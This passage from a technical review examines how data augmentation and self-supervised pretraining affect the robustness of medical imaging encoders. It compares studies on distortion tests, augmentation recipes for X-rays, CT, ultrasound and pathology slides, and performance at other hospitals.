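| | Brain scans (Fedorov) | X-rays and CT (Navarro) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining task** | Mostly matching two types of scan | Rearranging shuffled pieces |
| **Images for pretraining** | Largely the same subjects as for supervised training | The other 99% of the X-rays; 913 additional CT scans |
| **Labels for the supervised model** | Several hundred subjects | 1% of the X-rays; 8 CT scans |
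| **Use of the encoder** | Frozen, with a linear probe | Fine-tuned |

In the X-ray and CT study, the self-supervised model trained on many images that the supervised model never saw. Navarro and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to this and partly to the spatial nature of the puzzle. In the brain-scan study, the supervised model had labels for most of the same people, so self-supervision added much less new data. The exception is fALFF, where matching gave the encoder indirect access to a clearer T1 scan of each subject. This may explain why self-supervision did better on fALFF, though neither study tested the explanation directly. Fine-tuning could also have corrected weaknesses that a linear probe on a frozen encoder would expose.

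Navarro and colleagues show that accuracy on undistorted images is a poor predictor of robustness, so a team that chooses an augmentation recipe by its score on familiar images may not get a robust model. They did not vary augmentation, so their gains are not evidence that it helps.

### Searching for the worst distortion

Testing a model with random noise may miss the distortion settings that cause it to fail. *REET* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2022) introduced a toolbox that searches for those settings in tissue images. It covers noise, geometric changes, and changes in stain, focus, compression, resolution and brightness. For some distortions, the search uses the model's gradients, which measure how each setting affects the error, while for others, such as rotation, it tries random settings.

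In July 2026, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, used the toolbox to test twelve pathology foundation models, along with two older convolutional networks (ResNets). They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on each of four sets of tissue images, mostly to distinguish tumour from other tissue. For an image x with true label y, the search solves

max L(f(T(x; φ)), y), with φ no more than ε away from no distortion

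T is the distortion, φ its settings (such as the angle of rotation), f the encoder with its probe, and L the prediction error. The budget ε limits how far the settings can change. The Perturbation Performance Index (PPI) is the average AUROC over evenly spaced budgets, from the smallest to the largest for that distortion. For example, hypothetical AUROCs of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25 at five budgets would give a PPI of 0.60.

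| Distortion | Approximate PPI |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, compression | 0.4–0.6 |
| Stain and colour | 0.6–0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8–1.0 |

The low figures show worst-case performance and do not mean that ordinary noise makes these models useless. The search uses the true label to find the most damaging setting for each image, so it can push AUROC below 0.5, which random noise would rarely do. The ranking of distortions also depends on the maximum budget set for each, and there is no natural way to match an amount of noise to an angle of rotation. Comparisons between models under the same distortion are more reliable. The foundation models generally did better than the ResNets, and EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon v2 ranked highest.

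Larger models were not consistently more robust. The correlation between the number of parameters and the mean PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the datasets. Robustness improved modestly from small to mid-sized models and levelled off at roughly 300–600 million parameters. GigaPath and the two H-Optimus models, which have more than a billion parameters, were no more robust than mid-sized models and sometimes less so. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that pretraining data and design matter more than size. That is plausible, but the models differ in all three, and the study doesn't isolate the effect of any of them or of augmentation.

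Yajnik and colleagues acknowledge that controlled distortions do not reflect wider differences in scanners, staining and patients, so they also grouped images by the similarity of their representations, trained a probe on four groups and tested it on the remaining one. Compared with random splits, the average AUROC fell by 0.02 on one dataset and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. Part of the PanNuke drop probably reflects an inflated random-split score, because its random splits can put images from one patient in both training and test sets. Virchow2, UNI2 and the H-Optimus models lost about 0.07 on average, while some smaller models and ResNets lost up to 0.36. Model size was again a weak predictor of the score (correlation 0.22, p = 0.096). These groups are closer to a real shift than added noise is, but they do not represent different hospitals, and a group might, for instance, consist of one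 kind of tissue.

### When training and test distortions are alike

Distortion tests favour models trained on similar distortions because, in the theory of contrastive pretraining, the ideal encoder discards whatever the augmentations vary. If the augmentations include noise, a noise test mainly checks whether pretraining worked as intended. Fedorov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.0 in pretraining and tested with noise from 0 to 2.0, so training covered the lower half of the test range. Results were mixed on their other distortions, which were a fairer test of the method.

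Foote and colleagues trained a supervised tumour detector on the damaging distortions that their toolbox found, then tested it with the same toolbox. The fooling rate, which measures how often a distortion changes the model's prediction, dropped significantly, but accuracy on ordinary images improved only slightly.

Studies of photographs have examined this bias more systematically. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that the similarity between training augmentations and test distortions correlated strongly with performance. Several augmentation methods that had done well on a standard set of distortions did significantly worse on distortions chosen to look different from it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) trained networks on a few distortions at a time and found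 that the networks were mostly robust only to the distortions they had been trained on.

The brain encoders that Mielcarz and colleagues tested follow this pattern less closely. The team applied seven distortions, each at five settings, to scans of 95 patients with brain tumours from six centres in Nigeria, producing 13,300 distorted volumes. They measured each encoder's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among patients' representations before and after distortion. A value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged.

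The most stable encoder was 3DINO, a self-distillation model from *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (Xu, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). Its pretraining included added noise, contrast changes and Gibbs ringing, and its CKA stayed high under all three. Its CKA fell more under spikes and strong bias fields, which its pretraining did not include. Neuro-SimCLR, from *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (Kaczmarek, Szeto and colleagues, 2025), was sensitive to noise. Its pretraining included crops, flips, rotation and changes in intensity and contrast, but no added noise.

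However, two encoders were also stable under distortions they had not trained on, 3DINO under ghosting and Neuro-SimCLR under both ghosting and Gibbs ringing. The compared encoders also differ in design, training data and image preparation. The comparison is consistent with the idea that pretraining with a particular alteration makes an encoder robust to the matching distortion, but only an experiment that changed the augmentations alone could confirm this.

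BrainDINO, a self-distillation model, is another exception. In *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained it on 6.6 million slices from 20 datasets with only crops, flips and blur, plus masking. They then ran a test much like the one on OASIS-3, using frozen encoders to distinguish healthy subjects, people with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's patients. The scores below are AUROCs averaged over the three groups.

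| Encoder | Clean | Strong contrast change | Strong Gibbs ringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainDINO | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| BM-MAE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| BrainMVP | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| BrainIAC | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

BrainDINO was robust to Gibbs ringing, although it hadn't been trained on it, and scored 0.71 under a strong bias field. Varied training data may have provided some of the robustness that would otherwise have to come from augmentation. BrainIAC's score dropped less than BrainDINO's under the contrast change (0.04 versus 0.06), but BrainIAC scored lower throughout.

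### From a distortion to a real hospital

The effect of a distortion depends on the task as well as the encoder. Gibbs ringing had essentially no effect on BrainDINO's staging of Alzheimer's disease, but it made tumour outlines substantially less accurate for every encoder that Wu and colleagues tested, probably because outlining needs fine detail at the edges. Testing an encoder on one task is therefore not enough to show that it is suitable for general use.

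Changes in the representation are even less direct evidence. Mielcarz and colleagues found that BrainIAC's CKA approached zero under k-space distortions, yet its staging score barely changed under Gibbs ringing in the table above. The two studies used different patients and settings, and BrainIAC's staging accuracy was already low, but a large change in the representation need not produce an equally large change in a diagnosis. Some changes are even intended. BrainFM, another encoder in the CKA comparison, was trained partly to estimate the bias field in a scan, so its representation ought to change when the bias field does.

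Mielcarz and colleagues also tested TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines brain tissue and tumours, on scans with these distortions. Ghosting affected the model's outlines most. The overlap (Dice score) between its outlines on clean and distorted scans fell from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. The same ghosting hardly affected the representations of 3DINO and Neuro-SimCLR. The Dice scores compare TumorSynth's outlines with each other rather than with an expert's, so they measure consistency, not accuracy.

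At a new hospital, several of these changes may occur together, along with changes in the patients that distorting existing scans would not reproduce. For photographs, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found that robustness to synthetic distortions did not promote robustness to real shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of distortions predicted robustness to natural changes much better than others. A well-chosen set might therefore work as a rough screen for medical models, but researchers would have to validate it against results from real hospitals. The KiTS2019 result is encouraging because pretraining helped on both distorted and real images, but it covers only one pair of models on one new dataset.

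Robustness measured at one hospital may also weaken at another. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) measured the certified robustness of supervised tumour classifiers on Camelyon17. Certified robustness is a guarantee that a prediction will stay the same under any change up to a given size. Only some of this robustness carried over to a hospital not included in training, both for changes to individual pixels and for changes of scale.

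Distortion tests also can't measure how much of the out-of-distribution gap augmentation closes, because they use no data from the new hospital. If augmentation raises AUROC on scans with added noise from 0.70 to 0.80, the model has become less sensitive to that noise. How much this helps at a particular hospital depends on how noisy its scans are and how much of the original drop in performance came from noise.

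## Experiments that vary the augmentations used in pretraining

To isolate the effect of augmentation, researchers must pretrain the same network on the same images several times, changing only the augmentations. Such experiments are rare in medicine. Gokmen and Bumgardner (2025), in *DINO-MX*, observe that developers of medical foundation models mostly use augmentations designed for photographs, and that few studies show how others would perform. Most of the available experiments test encoders only on new patients from a source already seen in training. Only those on chest X-rays and lung ultrasound also compare several augmentation recipes on data from other hospitals.

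### Chest X-rays: cropping matters most

Van der Sluijs and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using SimSiam and MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays from Boston. They left one view of each image unaltered and applied one or two alterations to the other. Cropping kept between 20% and 100% of the image and enlarged it to full size. The other alterations were quarter-turn rotations, cutout (blanking a rectangle), brightness and contrast changes, noise, blur, and a Sobel filter, which leaves mainly edges. They then trained a linear probe on labelled MIMIC-CXR images to recognise seven conditions and normal X-rays. The table gives the probe's average AUROC on other images from the same collection, using the better order for each pair of alterations.

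| Alteration | Without cropping | With cropping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.668 | 0.745 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.694 | 0.761 |
| Sobel filter | 0.685 | 0.755 |
| Noise | 0.671 | 0.754 |
| Blur | 0.671 | 0.751 |
| Rotation | 0.668 | 0.748 |
| Cutout | 0.671 | 0.747 |

Cropping alone improved the score by 0.077 over no augmentation, while the best pair improved it by 0.093. No pair without cropping scored above 0.714. In photographs, cropping works well mainly when combined with colour distortion or a Sobel filter. Cropping may have depended less on a second augmentation here because X-rays have no colours for two crops to share.

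The score of 0.668 without augmentation is surprisingly high, since the pretraining task is then just to match two identical images, which is trivial. The score may largely reflect what a probe can extract from a network that has learned very little. The experiments did not include an untrained encoder, which would have been a useful comparison.

Heavier augmentation brought no further gain. RandAugment, set to apply three alterations at a time, also reached about 0.76. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found no benefit from adding a third alteration to the best pair, including less common ones such as motion blur and smooth warping. The best strength depended on whether they altered one view or both. Crops of 20–50% of the image worked best for one view, and milder crops of 30–90% for both. Their final recipe applied crops and changes in brightness and contrast to both views, and scored 0.760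 after longer pretraining.

Supervised networks scored 0.710 when trained from scratch and 0.742 when they started from ImageNet weights. This comparison favours self-supervision because the supervised networks were trained without augmentation. When van der Sluijs and colleagues repeated the pretraining and probing on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, the comparison came out differently, with the best pair scoring 0.736, below the 0.757 of a supervised network trained from scratch. Every pair with cropping again beat every pair without it, judging by the scores for individual conditions.

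### Polyps and CT: how much alteration to use

A much smaller experiment favoured augmentation without random crops. In *Stronger is not better*, Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025) pretrained with SimCLR on 1,000 polyp images, then trained a network to outline the polyps. They compared SimCLR's standard augmentations (random crops, colour distortion and blur) with basic ones (resizing, rotation and horizontal flips). Their main score was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover.

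| Batch size | Starting weights | Standard set | Basic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Random | 0.693 | 0.726 |
| 16 | Random | 0.731 | 0.757 |
| 32 | Random | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| 64 | ImageNet | 0.819 | 0.820 |

The advantage of the basic set shrank from 0.033 to 0.019 as the batch grew, and almost disappeared in the last row. The starting weights also differ in that row, so either they or the batch size could explain the change. With eight images in a batch, each view has only 14 negatives, so these results may be weak evidence of how SimCLR behaves under normal conditions.

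Idris and colleagues conclude that augmentations should suit the dataset and need not be strong. That is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The test set had about 200 images from the same collection, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The two recipes also differ in several augmentations at once, so it is unclear whether the crops, the colour changes or the blur caused the worse result. The experiment did not include a network without pretraining, so it is also unclear how much either recipe helped.

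*Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind and strength of augmentation separately. Its method, MASS, first uses SAM2, a model trained on everyday images, to draw hundreds or thousands of rough, unlabelled outlines of objects in each 3D scan. MASS then makes two augmented views of the scan, marks one outlined region in the first view and trains a network to find the same region in the second. After pretraining on abdominal CT, the network outlined organs in test scans using a single labelled scan as a guide.

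| Kind of alteration | Dice | Strength, with both kinds | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial only | 0.607 | Small | 0.613 |
| Appearance only | 0.546 | Medium | 0.655 |
| Both | 0.655 | Large | 0.629 |

The spatial alterations rotated, resized and sheared the scan. The appearance alterations changed brightness, contrast and gamma (a nonlinear brightness adjustment) and added blur or noise. Appearance alterations alone scored low because they leave the region in the same place in both views, so the network can copy its position without recognising the organ. Spatial alterations remove that shortcut, much as cropping makes matching harder in SimSiam.

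The result for strength is less certain. In the main experiments, results for the same setting had a standard deviation of 0.018 over three runs, so the difference of 0.026 between medium and large alterations could partly be chance. The collection has only 30 scans, five of them for testing. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tested MASS on datasets absent from pretraining, but only with the final recipe, so the comparison of alterations covers only scans from datasets used in pretraining.

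### Ultrasound and tissue slides: the best recipe depends on the task

Alterations modelled on the scanner sound preferable to ones borrowed from photography. VanBerlo, Hoey and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound*, tested this idea by pretraining SimCLR on more than 59,000 lung ultrasound videos. They compared three recipes:

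- **Standard:** crops, flips, colour jitter, conversion to greyscale, blur and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels.
- **Ultrasound-specific:** twelve alterations that keep most of the picture in view, including simulated changes of probe, imaging depth and speckle noise.
- **Hybrid:** crops, colour jitter, local contrast enhancement, and rotation with a shift.

An ultrasound expert looked at pairs of views from 50 images without knowing which recipe had produced them, and judged that the two views gave the same clinical impression in 70% of the ultrasound-specific pairs and 58% of the standard pairs. But preserving the clinical impression did not guarantee a better encoder.

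VanBerlo and colleagues next left out one alteration at a time and trained linear probes on familiar data for two tasks: telling B-lines (bright streaks that indicate fluid or thickening in the lung) from the A-lines of normal lung, and detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Removing crops from the standard recipe lowered average AUROC from 0.978 to 0.864 for B-lines and from 0.852 to 0.695 for effusion. Removing any other standard alteration lowered either average by at most 0.012. In the ultrasound-specific recipe, the median score for B-lines improved significantly after removing the step that adds Gaussian noise, the step that adds scattered black and white pixels, or the denoising step. Imitating a real scanner imperfection therefore does not always help, at least on familiar images.

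The ranking changed when the task was to distinguish COVID-19 pneumonia from other pneumonia, other lung disease and normal lung. Linear probes on the encoders from the same hospital's videos scored 0.836 with the ultrasound-specific recipe, 0.784 with the standard one and 0.713 with the hybrid. VanBerlo and colleagues attribute this to cropping, which breaks up the image when the diagnosis depends on several findings across the whole of it. The explanation is plausible, though the test set contained only 31 videos.

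The best augmentations for tissue slides also depend on the task. *Learning Representations with Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Histopathology Applications* (2021) compares eight combinations of augmentations for SimCLR, all built on flips, rotation and colour jitter. Adding random scaling worked best for breast tissue. For skin, the best additions were a grid-like warp and a shuffling operation, both of which disturb the arrangement of cells.

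Kang, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets*, point out that the strong colour jitter typical of self-supervised training makes tissue look highly unrealistic, so they used weaker jitter and occasional conversion to greyscale. Their main models added a version of RandStainNA, which measures the colours of the training slides and recolours each image to match a random draw from that range. *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology* (2023) reports better results in pilot experiments from adding RandStainNA to ordinary colour jitter. Because RandStainNA takes its range from the training slides, it will rarely reproduce the colours of a new hospital whose stain lies well outside that range. Kang and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on separate parts of the same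 datasets, so their scores do not measure performance at an unseen hospital.

### When an alteration changes the diagnosis

Cropping, darkening or mirroring a medical image can remove or reverse the feature that determines its label, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the same changes. In supervised training, the altered medical image then has the wrong label. In pretraining that matches augmented views of the same image, the encoder may learn to ignore the disease.

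**Cropping can remove a lesion.** VanBerlo and colleagues show an ultrasound image in which one crop contains a B-line and the other does not. They also show a crop that hides most of a pleural effusion. Standard crops keep between 8% and 100% of an image, or 54% on average. By a rough calculation that treats every position as equally likely, a very small lesion appears in both crops of an image about 29% of the time and in just one about 50% of the time. Raising the minimum crop to half the image changes these figures to 56% and 38%.

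Yet small crops worked well for B-lines and effusion, with the best results at a minimum crop size of about 10%. VanBerlo and colleagues suggest that the encoder still receives enough pairs containing parts of these objects to learn their shape and texture. This may not hold for a tiny lung nodule, which fills much less of the image and can be cropped out completely.

Resizing crops can also matter, because enlarging a crop of tissue makes its cells look bigger, and pathologists use the size of cell nuclei to help judge a cancer. The developers of the pathology model Virchow2 replaced this resizing step with "extended context translation", according to Microsoft's model card. As the name suggests, this method obtains different views by shifting the window within a larger area of tissue, so it depends less on enlargement. *DaX* (2026), by contrast, describes a pathology model that uses random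 cropping and scaling, starting from four standard magnifications. The aim is for the encoder to work at magnifications in between.

These choices reflect different goals, and neither model tests them in isolation. Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024), in *Virchow2*, credit the model's performance to a combination of methods adapted to pathology, more data and a larger network, so its strong results do not show how much the new cropping method contributed.

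**Intensity can have a fixed meaning.** CT measures density on a fixed scale in Hounsfield units (HU), where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. A typical setting for viewing soft tissue spans 350 HU, so shifting brightness by a tenth of that range moves every tissue by 35 HU. Healthy liver measures roughly 60 HU without a contrast agent, while a fatty liver can fall below 40. The shift could therefore make a healthy liver look fatty, although comparing it with the spleen in the same scan might still distinguish the two. Conventional MRI has no fixed scale, so the same change often resembles an ordinary difference between scanners. The effect of a brightness change also depends on the task. MASS benefited from changing the brightness of CT scans because an organ's outline depends more on shape and local contrast than on exact density.

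A horizontal flip exchanges left and right. The heart normally points to the left, so a mirrored chest X-ray can resemble dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right. In a task that labels the two kidneys separately, mirroring a scan without exchanging the labels makes both labels wrong. The augmentations listed for MASS include no flips. Tissue on a slide has no natural orientation, so Kang and colleagues could safely add vertical flips. In lung ultrasound, leaving out horizontal flips made no significant difference to the detection of B-lines or effusions, neither of which depends on the side.

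### Results at other hospitals

Van der Sluijs and colleagues chose their recipe on MIMIC-CXR, so its success there does not show that it was the best choice for other hospitals. In their appendix, they partly check this by testing six of the pairs on CheXpert and on VinDr-CXR, a collection from Vietnam. Both the pretraining and the linear probe used only MIMIC-CXR images, which come from Boston. The scores are average AUROCs.

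| Pair | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, brightness and contrast | 0.761 | 0.652 | 0.765 |
| Sobel filter, cropping | 0.755 | 0.653 | 0.760 |
| Cropping, noise | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.741 |
| Rotation, brightness and contrast | 0.714 | 0.635 | 0.697 |
| Brightness and contrast, Sobel filter | 0.708 | 0.637 | 0.679 |
| Rotation, Sobel filter | 0.705 | 0.613 | 0.655 |

Cropping helped at both new sources. The three pairs with cropping beat the other three by an average of 0.025 on CheXpert and 0.078 on VinDr-CXR, compared with 0.048 on MIMIC-CXR. Which augmentation was paired with cropping mattered much less, and the best pair on MIMIC-CXR came third on CheXpert by a tiny margin. The external test did not include RandAugment or training without augmentation. The experiment therefore supports cropping over several alternatives, but it cannot show how much augmentation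 as a whole improved performance at a new hospital.

Using cropping instead of rotation, alongside brightness and contrast changes, raised the CheXpert score from 0.635 to 0.652. A probe trained on CheXpert's own labels, using the final Boston encoder, reached 0.743. As a rough estimate, cropping therefore closed 0.017 of the 0.108 gap, or about 16%. The figure might have been different with a reference encoder also pretrained on CheXpert.

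With a probe trained in Boston, the final recipe scored only 0.649 on CheXpert. Retraining the probe alone raised the score by 0.094, to 0.743. The encoder therefore already contained much of the information needed for the California images, but the Boston probe did not use it correctly. Changing the pretraining augmentations may do little about that part of the loss.

Transfer to the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR looked much better. Without retraining, the final recipe averaged 0.805 on the four labels VinDr-CXR shares with MIMIC-CXR, while supervised networks trained on VinDr-CXR itself averaged 0.711 from scratch and 0.803 from ImageNet weights. However, those supervised networks were easier to beat because VinDr-CXR had far fewer labelled training images than CheXpert (about 15,000 against 169,000). On CheXpert, the supervised network trained from scratch scored 0.757, well above the 0.649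 for transfer. Several tables in the paper also give 0.765 instead of 0.805 for the transfer to VinDr-CXR without explanation, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The ultrasound experiment is a more direct test of imitating scanner differences. VanBerlo and colleagues had videos of 168 patients from another centre with different equipment. Flat linear transducers produced 27% of its videos, compared with 2% of the home test set, and Philips machines produced 26%, compared with 1%. The table shows AUROCs for linear classifiers trained on frozen features from the home centre's data.

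| Pretraining | B-lines, home | B-lines, other centre | Effusion, home | Effusion, other centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.970 | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| Ultrasound-specific | 0.953 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.870 |
| Hybrid | 0.971 | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet only | 0.949 | 0.770 | 0.864 | 0.840 |

The ultrasound-specific recipe, which simulated changes of probe, should have had an advantage at the other centre, but for B-lines it lost 0.143 while the standard recipe lost 0.102. For effusion, none of the three recipes lost more than 0.001, but the ultrasound-specific one still scored lowest. It also lacked the crops that were so important on familiar data, so these results don't prove that simulating probes is useless. A fair test would take a recipe with crops and compare its performance at the other centre with and without random probe changes. The closest experiment to this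 converted every fan-shaped image to a rectangular one before applying the hybrid recipe. That slightly reduced performance on familiar data, probably because it stretched the anatomy.

Pretraining helped less on B-lines once the networks were fine-tuned. At the other centre, a network that started from random weights scored 0.853, about the same as the ultrasound-specific (0.850) and hybrid (0.854) recipes. Only the standard recipe was clearly better, at 0.883. For effusion, the standard and hybrid recipes still clearly outperformed random weights (0.898 and 0.879 against 0.804), but the ultrasound-specific recipe scored only 0.536. It had also failed on the home test set, so the new equipment did not cause the failure.

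*Stain-invariant self supervised learning for histopathology image analysis* (Tiard, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports better robustness to stain differences across several centres. Its method recolours breast tissue images to a common standard during training and constrains the encoder's representations accordingly. Because the method changes the training objective as well as the images, the improvement cannot be attributed to recolouring alone.

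The pretraining objective can matter more than the augmentations. When van der Sluijs and colleagues kept their final X-ray recipe but replaced SimSiam with SimCLR, the CheXpert score rose from 0.649 to 0.709. This gain of 0.060 is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the six augmentation pairs they tested on CheXpert. Replacing SimSiam with DINO lowered the score to 0.606 with global crops only and to 0.581 with both global and local crops.

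## Comparisons between pretraining objectives and training stages

The pretraining objective affects performance directly, and it may also change how much an augmentation helps. The same augmentation may also help more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. To test this properly, researchers would combine each augmentation with each objective or stage, keep the images and labels the same, and evaluate every combination on data from a new hospital. Most of the available comparisons vary only one of these factors, and several also change the training data.

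### Eight objectives with one augmentation recipe

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş et al., 2025) compared eight pretraining objectives on eleven datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The datasets include skin photographs, blood cell images, chest X-rays and abdominal CT. All eight objectives, which include SimCLR and DINO, train the encoder to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

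The team pretrained an encoder on one dataset, froze it, and trained a linear probe with labels from each of the other ten. They report the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = 100 × (A_same − A_other) / A_same

A_same is the accuracy when pretraining and testing use the same dataset, and A_other is the accuracy when they use different ones. The table shows the average drop (%) for five objectives and some of the pretraining datasets. MoCo v3 and NNCLR are contrastive methods like SimCLR. Barlow Twins trains the encoder to make its output numbers uncorrelated, and ReSSL compares how each view relates to other images.

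| Pretraining images | Number | SimCLR | MoCo v3 | Barlow Twins | NNCLR | ReSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 89,996 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Abdominal CT | 13,000 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| Retinal photographs | 1,080 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 31.6 | 27.8 | 16.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 12.6 | 23.2 | 18.5 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
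| **Mean for all eleven datasets** | | 10.2 | 10.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 14.5 |

SimCLR and MoCo v3 each had the smallest drop for four of the eleven datasets. But the pretraining images mattered at least as much as the objective. With colon tissue or abdominal CT, the five objectives were within seven points of one another, while with 546 ultrasound images they ranged from 12.6% to 43.0%. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones also improved results on every test dataset, with average relative gains from 1.9% on chest X-rays to 13.2% on retinal scans.

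A small drop can also reflect a weak starting point. On images of kidney cells, ReSSL reached 48.4% accuracy after pretraining on the same dataset, and MoCo v3 reached 59.7%. If both models had 45% accuracy after transfer, the relative drop would be 7% for ReSSL and 25% for MoCo v3.

These tests differ greatly from a change of hospital. An encoder trained only on breast ultrasound is tested on blood cells, using a probe trained on labelled blood cell images. At an unseen hospital, the images are of a familiar kind, but no labels are available. The scores therefore measure how reusable an encoder's features are.

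Bundele and colleagues used the same crops, colour distortion, blur and flips for all eight objectives, so their comparisons also cannot show whether the value of augmentation depends on the objective. These augmentations closely resemble SimCLR's own, so they may have favoured SimCLR.

*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) varied augmentation in a similar transfer test, but with supervised networks and everyday images. Harun, Lee and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of each network, using labels from other image collections. Across 256 matched comparisons, the probe near the end of the network kept an average of 64.3% of the best layer's accuracy without augmentation and 78.4% with random crops and flips. Augmentation evidently made the later layers less specialised. Higher image resolution also helped,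 which is a reason for caution about the 64 × 64 images in most of the MedMNIST experiments. However, Bundele and colleagues report that their main findings held in short experiments with larger images.

### Detecting foreign images is a different task

Bundele and colleagues use "OOD" for a separate test, which measures how well an encoder's outputs can be used to detect images from other datasets. They calculated the average output for each class in the pretraining dataset, then scored each test image based on its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average, which accounts for the spread of outputs around the averages. AUROC in this test is the probability that an image from another dataset lies farther from its nearest average than an image from the pretraining dataset does. Average AUROC ranged from 0.85 for BYOL to 0.93 for NNCLR.

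Such a detector could stop a chest X-ray model from diagnosing a photograph of skin, but it does not show how accurate the model would be on X-rays from a new hospital. Detecting unfamiliar images can also conflict with staying accurate on them. A model should ideally produce much the same output for tumour slides from new and familiar hospitals, which would make the new slides harder to recognise as foreign.

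Transfer and detection diverged in the experiments with combined datasets. Pretraining on three abdominal CT datasets together improved transfer over using each alone, but generally made detection worse. Pretraining on a mixture of CT, tissue slides and chest X-rays improved detection without the same benefit for transfer. A high score for "OOD robustness" in this sense is therefore not evidence of a small OOD gap.

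### When cropping is almost enough

The amount of pretraining data may affect how much augmentation helps more than the objective does. Moutakanni and colleagues note that in earlier work on ImageNet, removing a single augmentation such as colour jitter or random rescaling lowered accuracy by at least 10 points. Their own DINOv2 encoders, trained on up to about 140 million images, needed little augmentation beyond cropping and masking. They warn that researchers with different amounts of data and computing power may reach very different conclusions about the same method.

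They also tested the encoders on four chest X-ray datasets. Pretraining used only ImageNet-22k and included no X-rays. Linear probes were then trained to predict the medical labels. The scores are AUROCs.

| Pretraining augmentation | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | VinDr-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 recipe | 0.753 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| Full recipe, same colour changes for all views | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.744 |
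| Crops with rescaling | 0.758 | 0.841 | 0.808 | 0.737 |
| Crops without rescaling | 0.755 | 0.830 | 0.825 | 0.742 |

The three reduced recipes beat the full one in eleven of twelve comparisons, by 0.025 at most. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that training an encoder to ignore colour and similar properties can harm its performance on new kinds of image.

This result supports simple augmentation recipes for chest X-rays, but it may not extend to tissue slides. X-rays are grey, so an encoder trained on them has little need to learn to ignore colour. Crops from the same tissue slide share its stain, and an encoder trained with crops alone can use that stain as a shortcut to match them. The test also didn't involve a change of hospital, and pretraining on photographs doesn't train an encoder to ignore differences between X-ray machines.

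Scale is also hard to judge in medicine. Azizi and colleagues pretrained REMEDIS on 50 million patches of tissue from 29,018 slides. Patches from one slide share its stain and scanner, so the number of patches overstates the variety that matters for a new hospital.

The medical comparisons above don't test whether masked reconstruction needs even less augmentation. Bundele and colleagues left masked reconstruction out, and the earlier comparison of SimSiam, SimCLR and DINO on X-rays covered only objectives that match views.

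The closest evidence comes from photographs. I-JEPA, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image, scored 71.3% with a linear probe on ImageNet, compared with 84.0% for DINOv2 trained with crops and masking. Both trained on ImageNet-22k, and I-JEPA had the larger network. However, DINOv2 also uses masked prediction, so this comparison does not separate the effect of masked prediction from that of crops. A linear probe may also understate what a masked encoder can do after fine-tuning. A fair medical comparison would require pretraining both kinds of encoder on the same scans, then testing each at another hospital with a linear probe and with fine-tuning.

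### Stain jitter after pretraining

Qu and Xie propose Connect Later, a method that uses generic augmentations such as crops in pretraining and saves targeted augmentations for fine-tuning. One encoder can then serve several tasks, each with augmentations suited to it.

The Camelyon17 test used SwAV for pretraining, which groups images into clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's cluster from another view. The whole network was then fine-tuned with or without stain colour jitter. Two baselines skipped pretraining, so the four conditions separate the effects of pretraining and jitter. The accuracies are averages over 20 runs.

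| Training | Familiar hospitals | New hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| Stain jitter, no pretraining | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Pretraining, no stain jitter | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Both | 98.5% | 94.9% |

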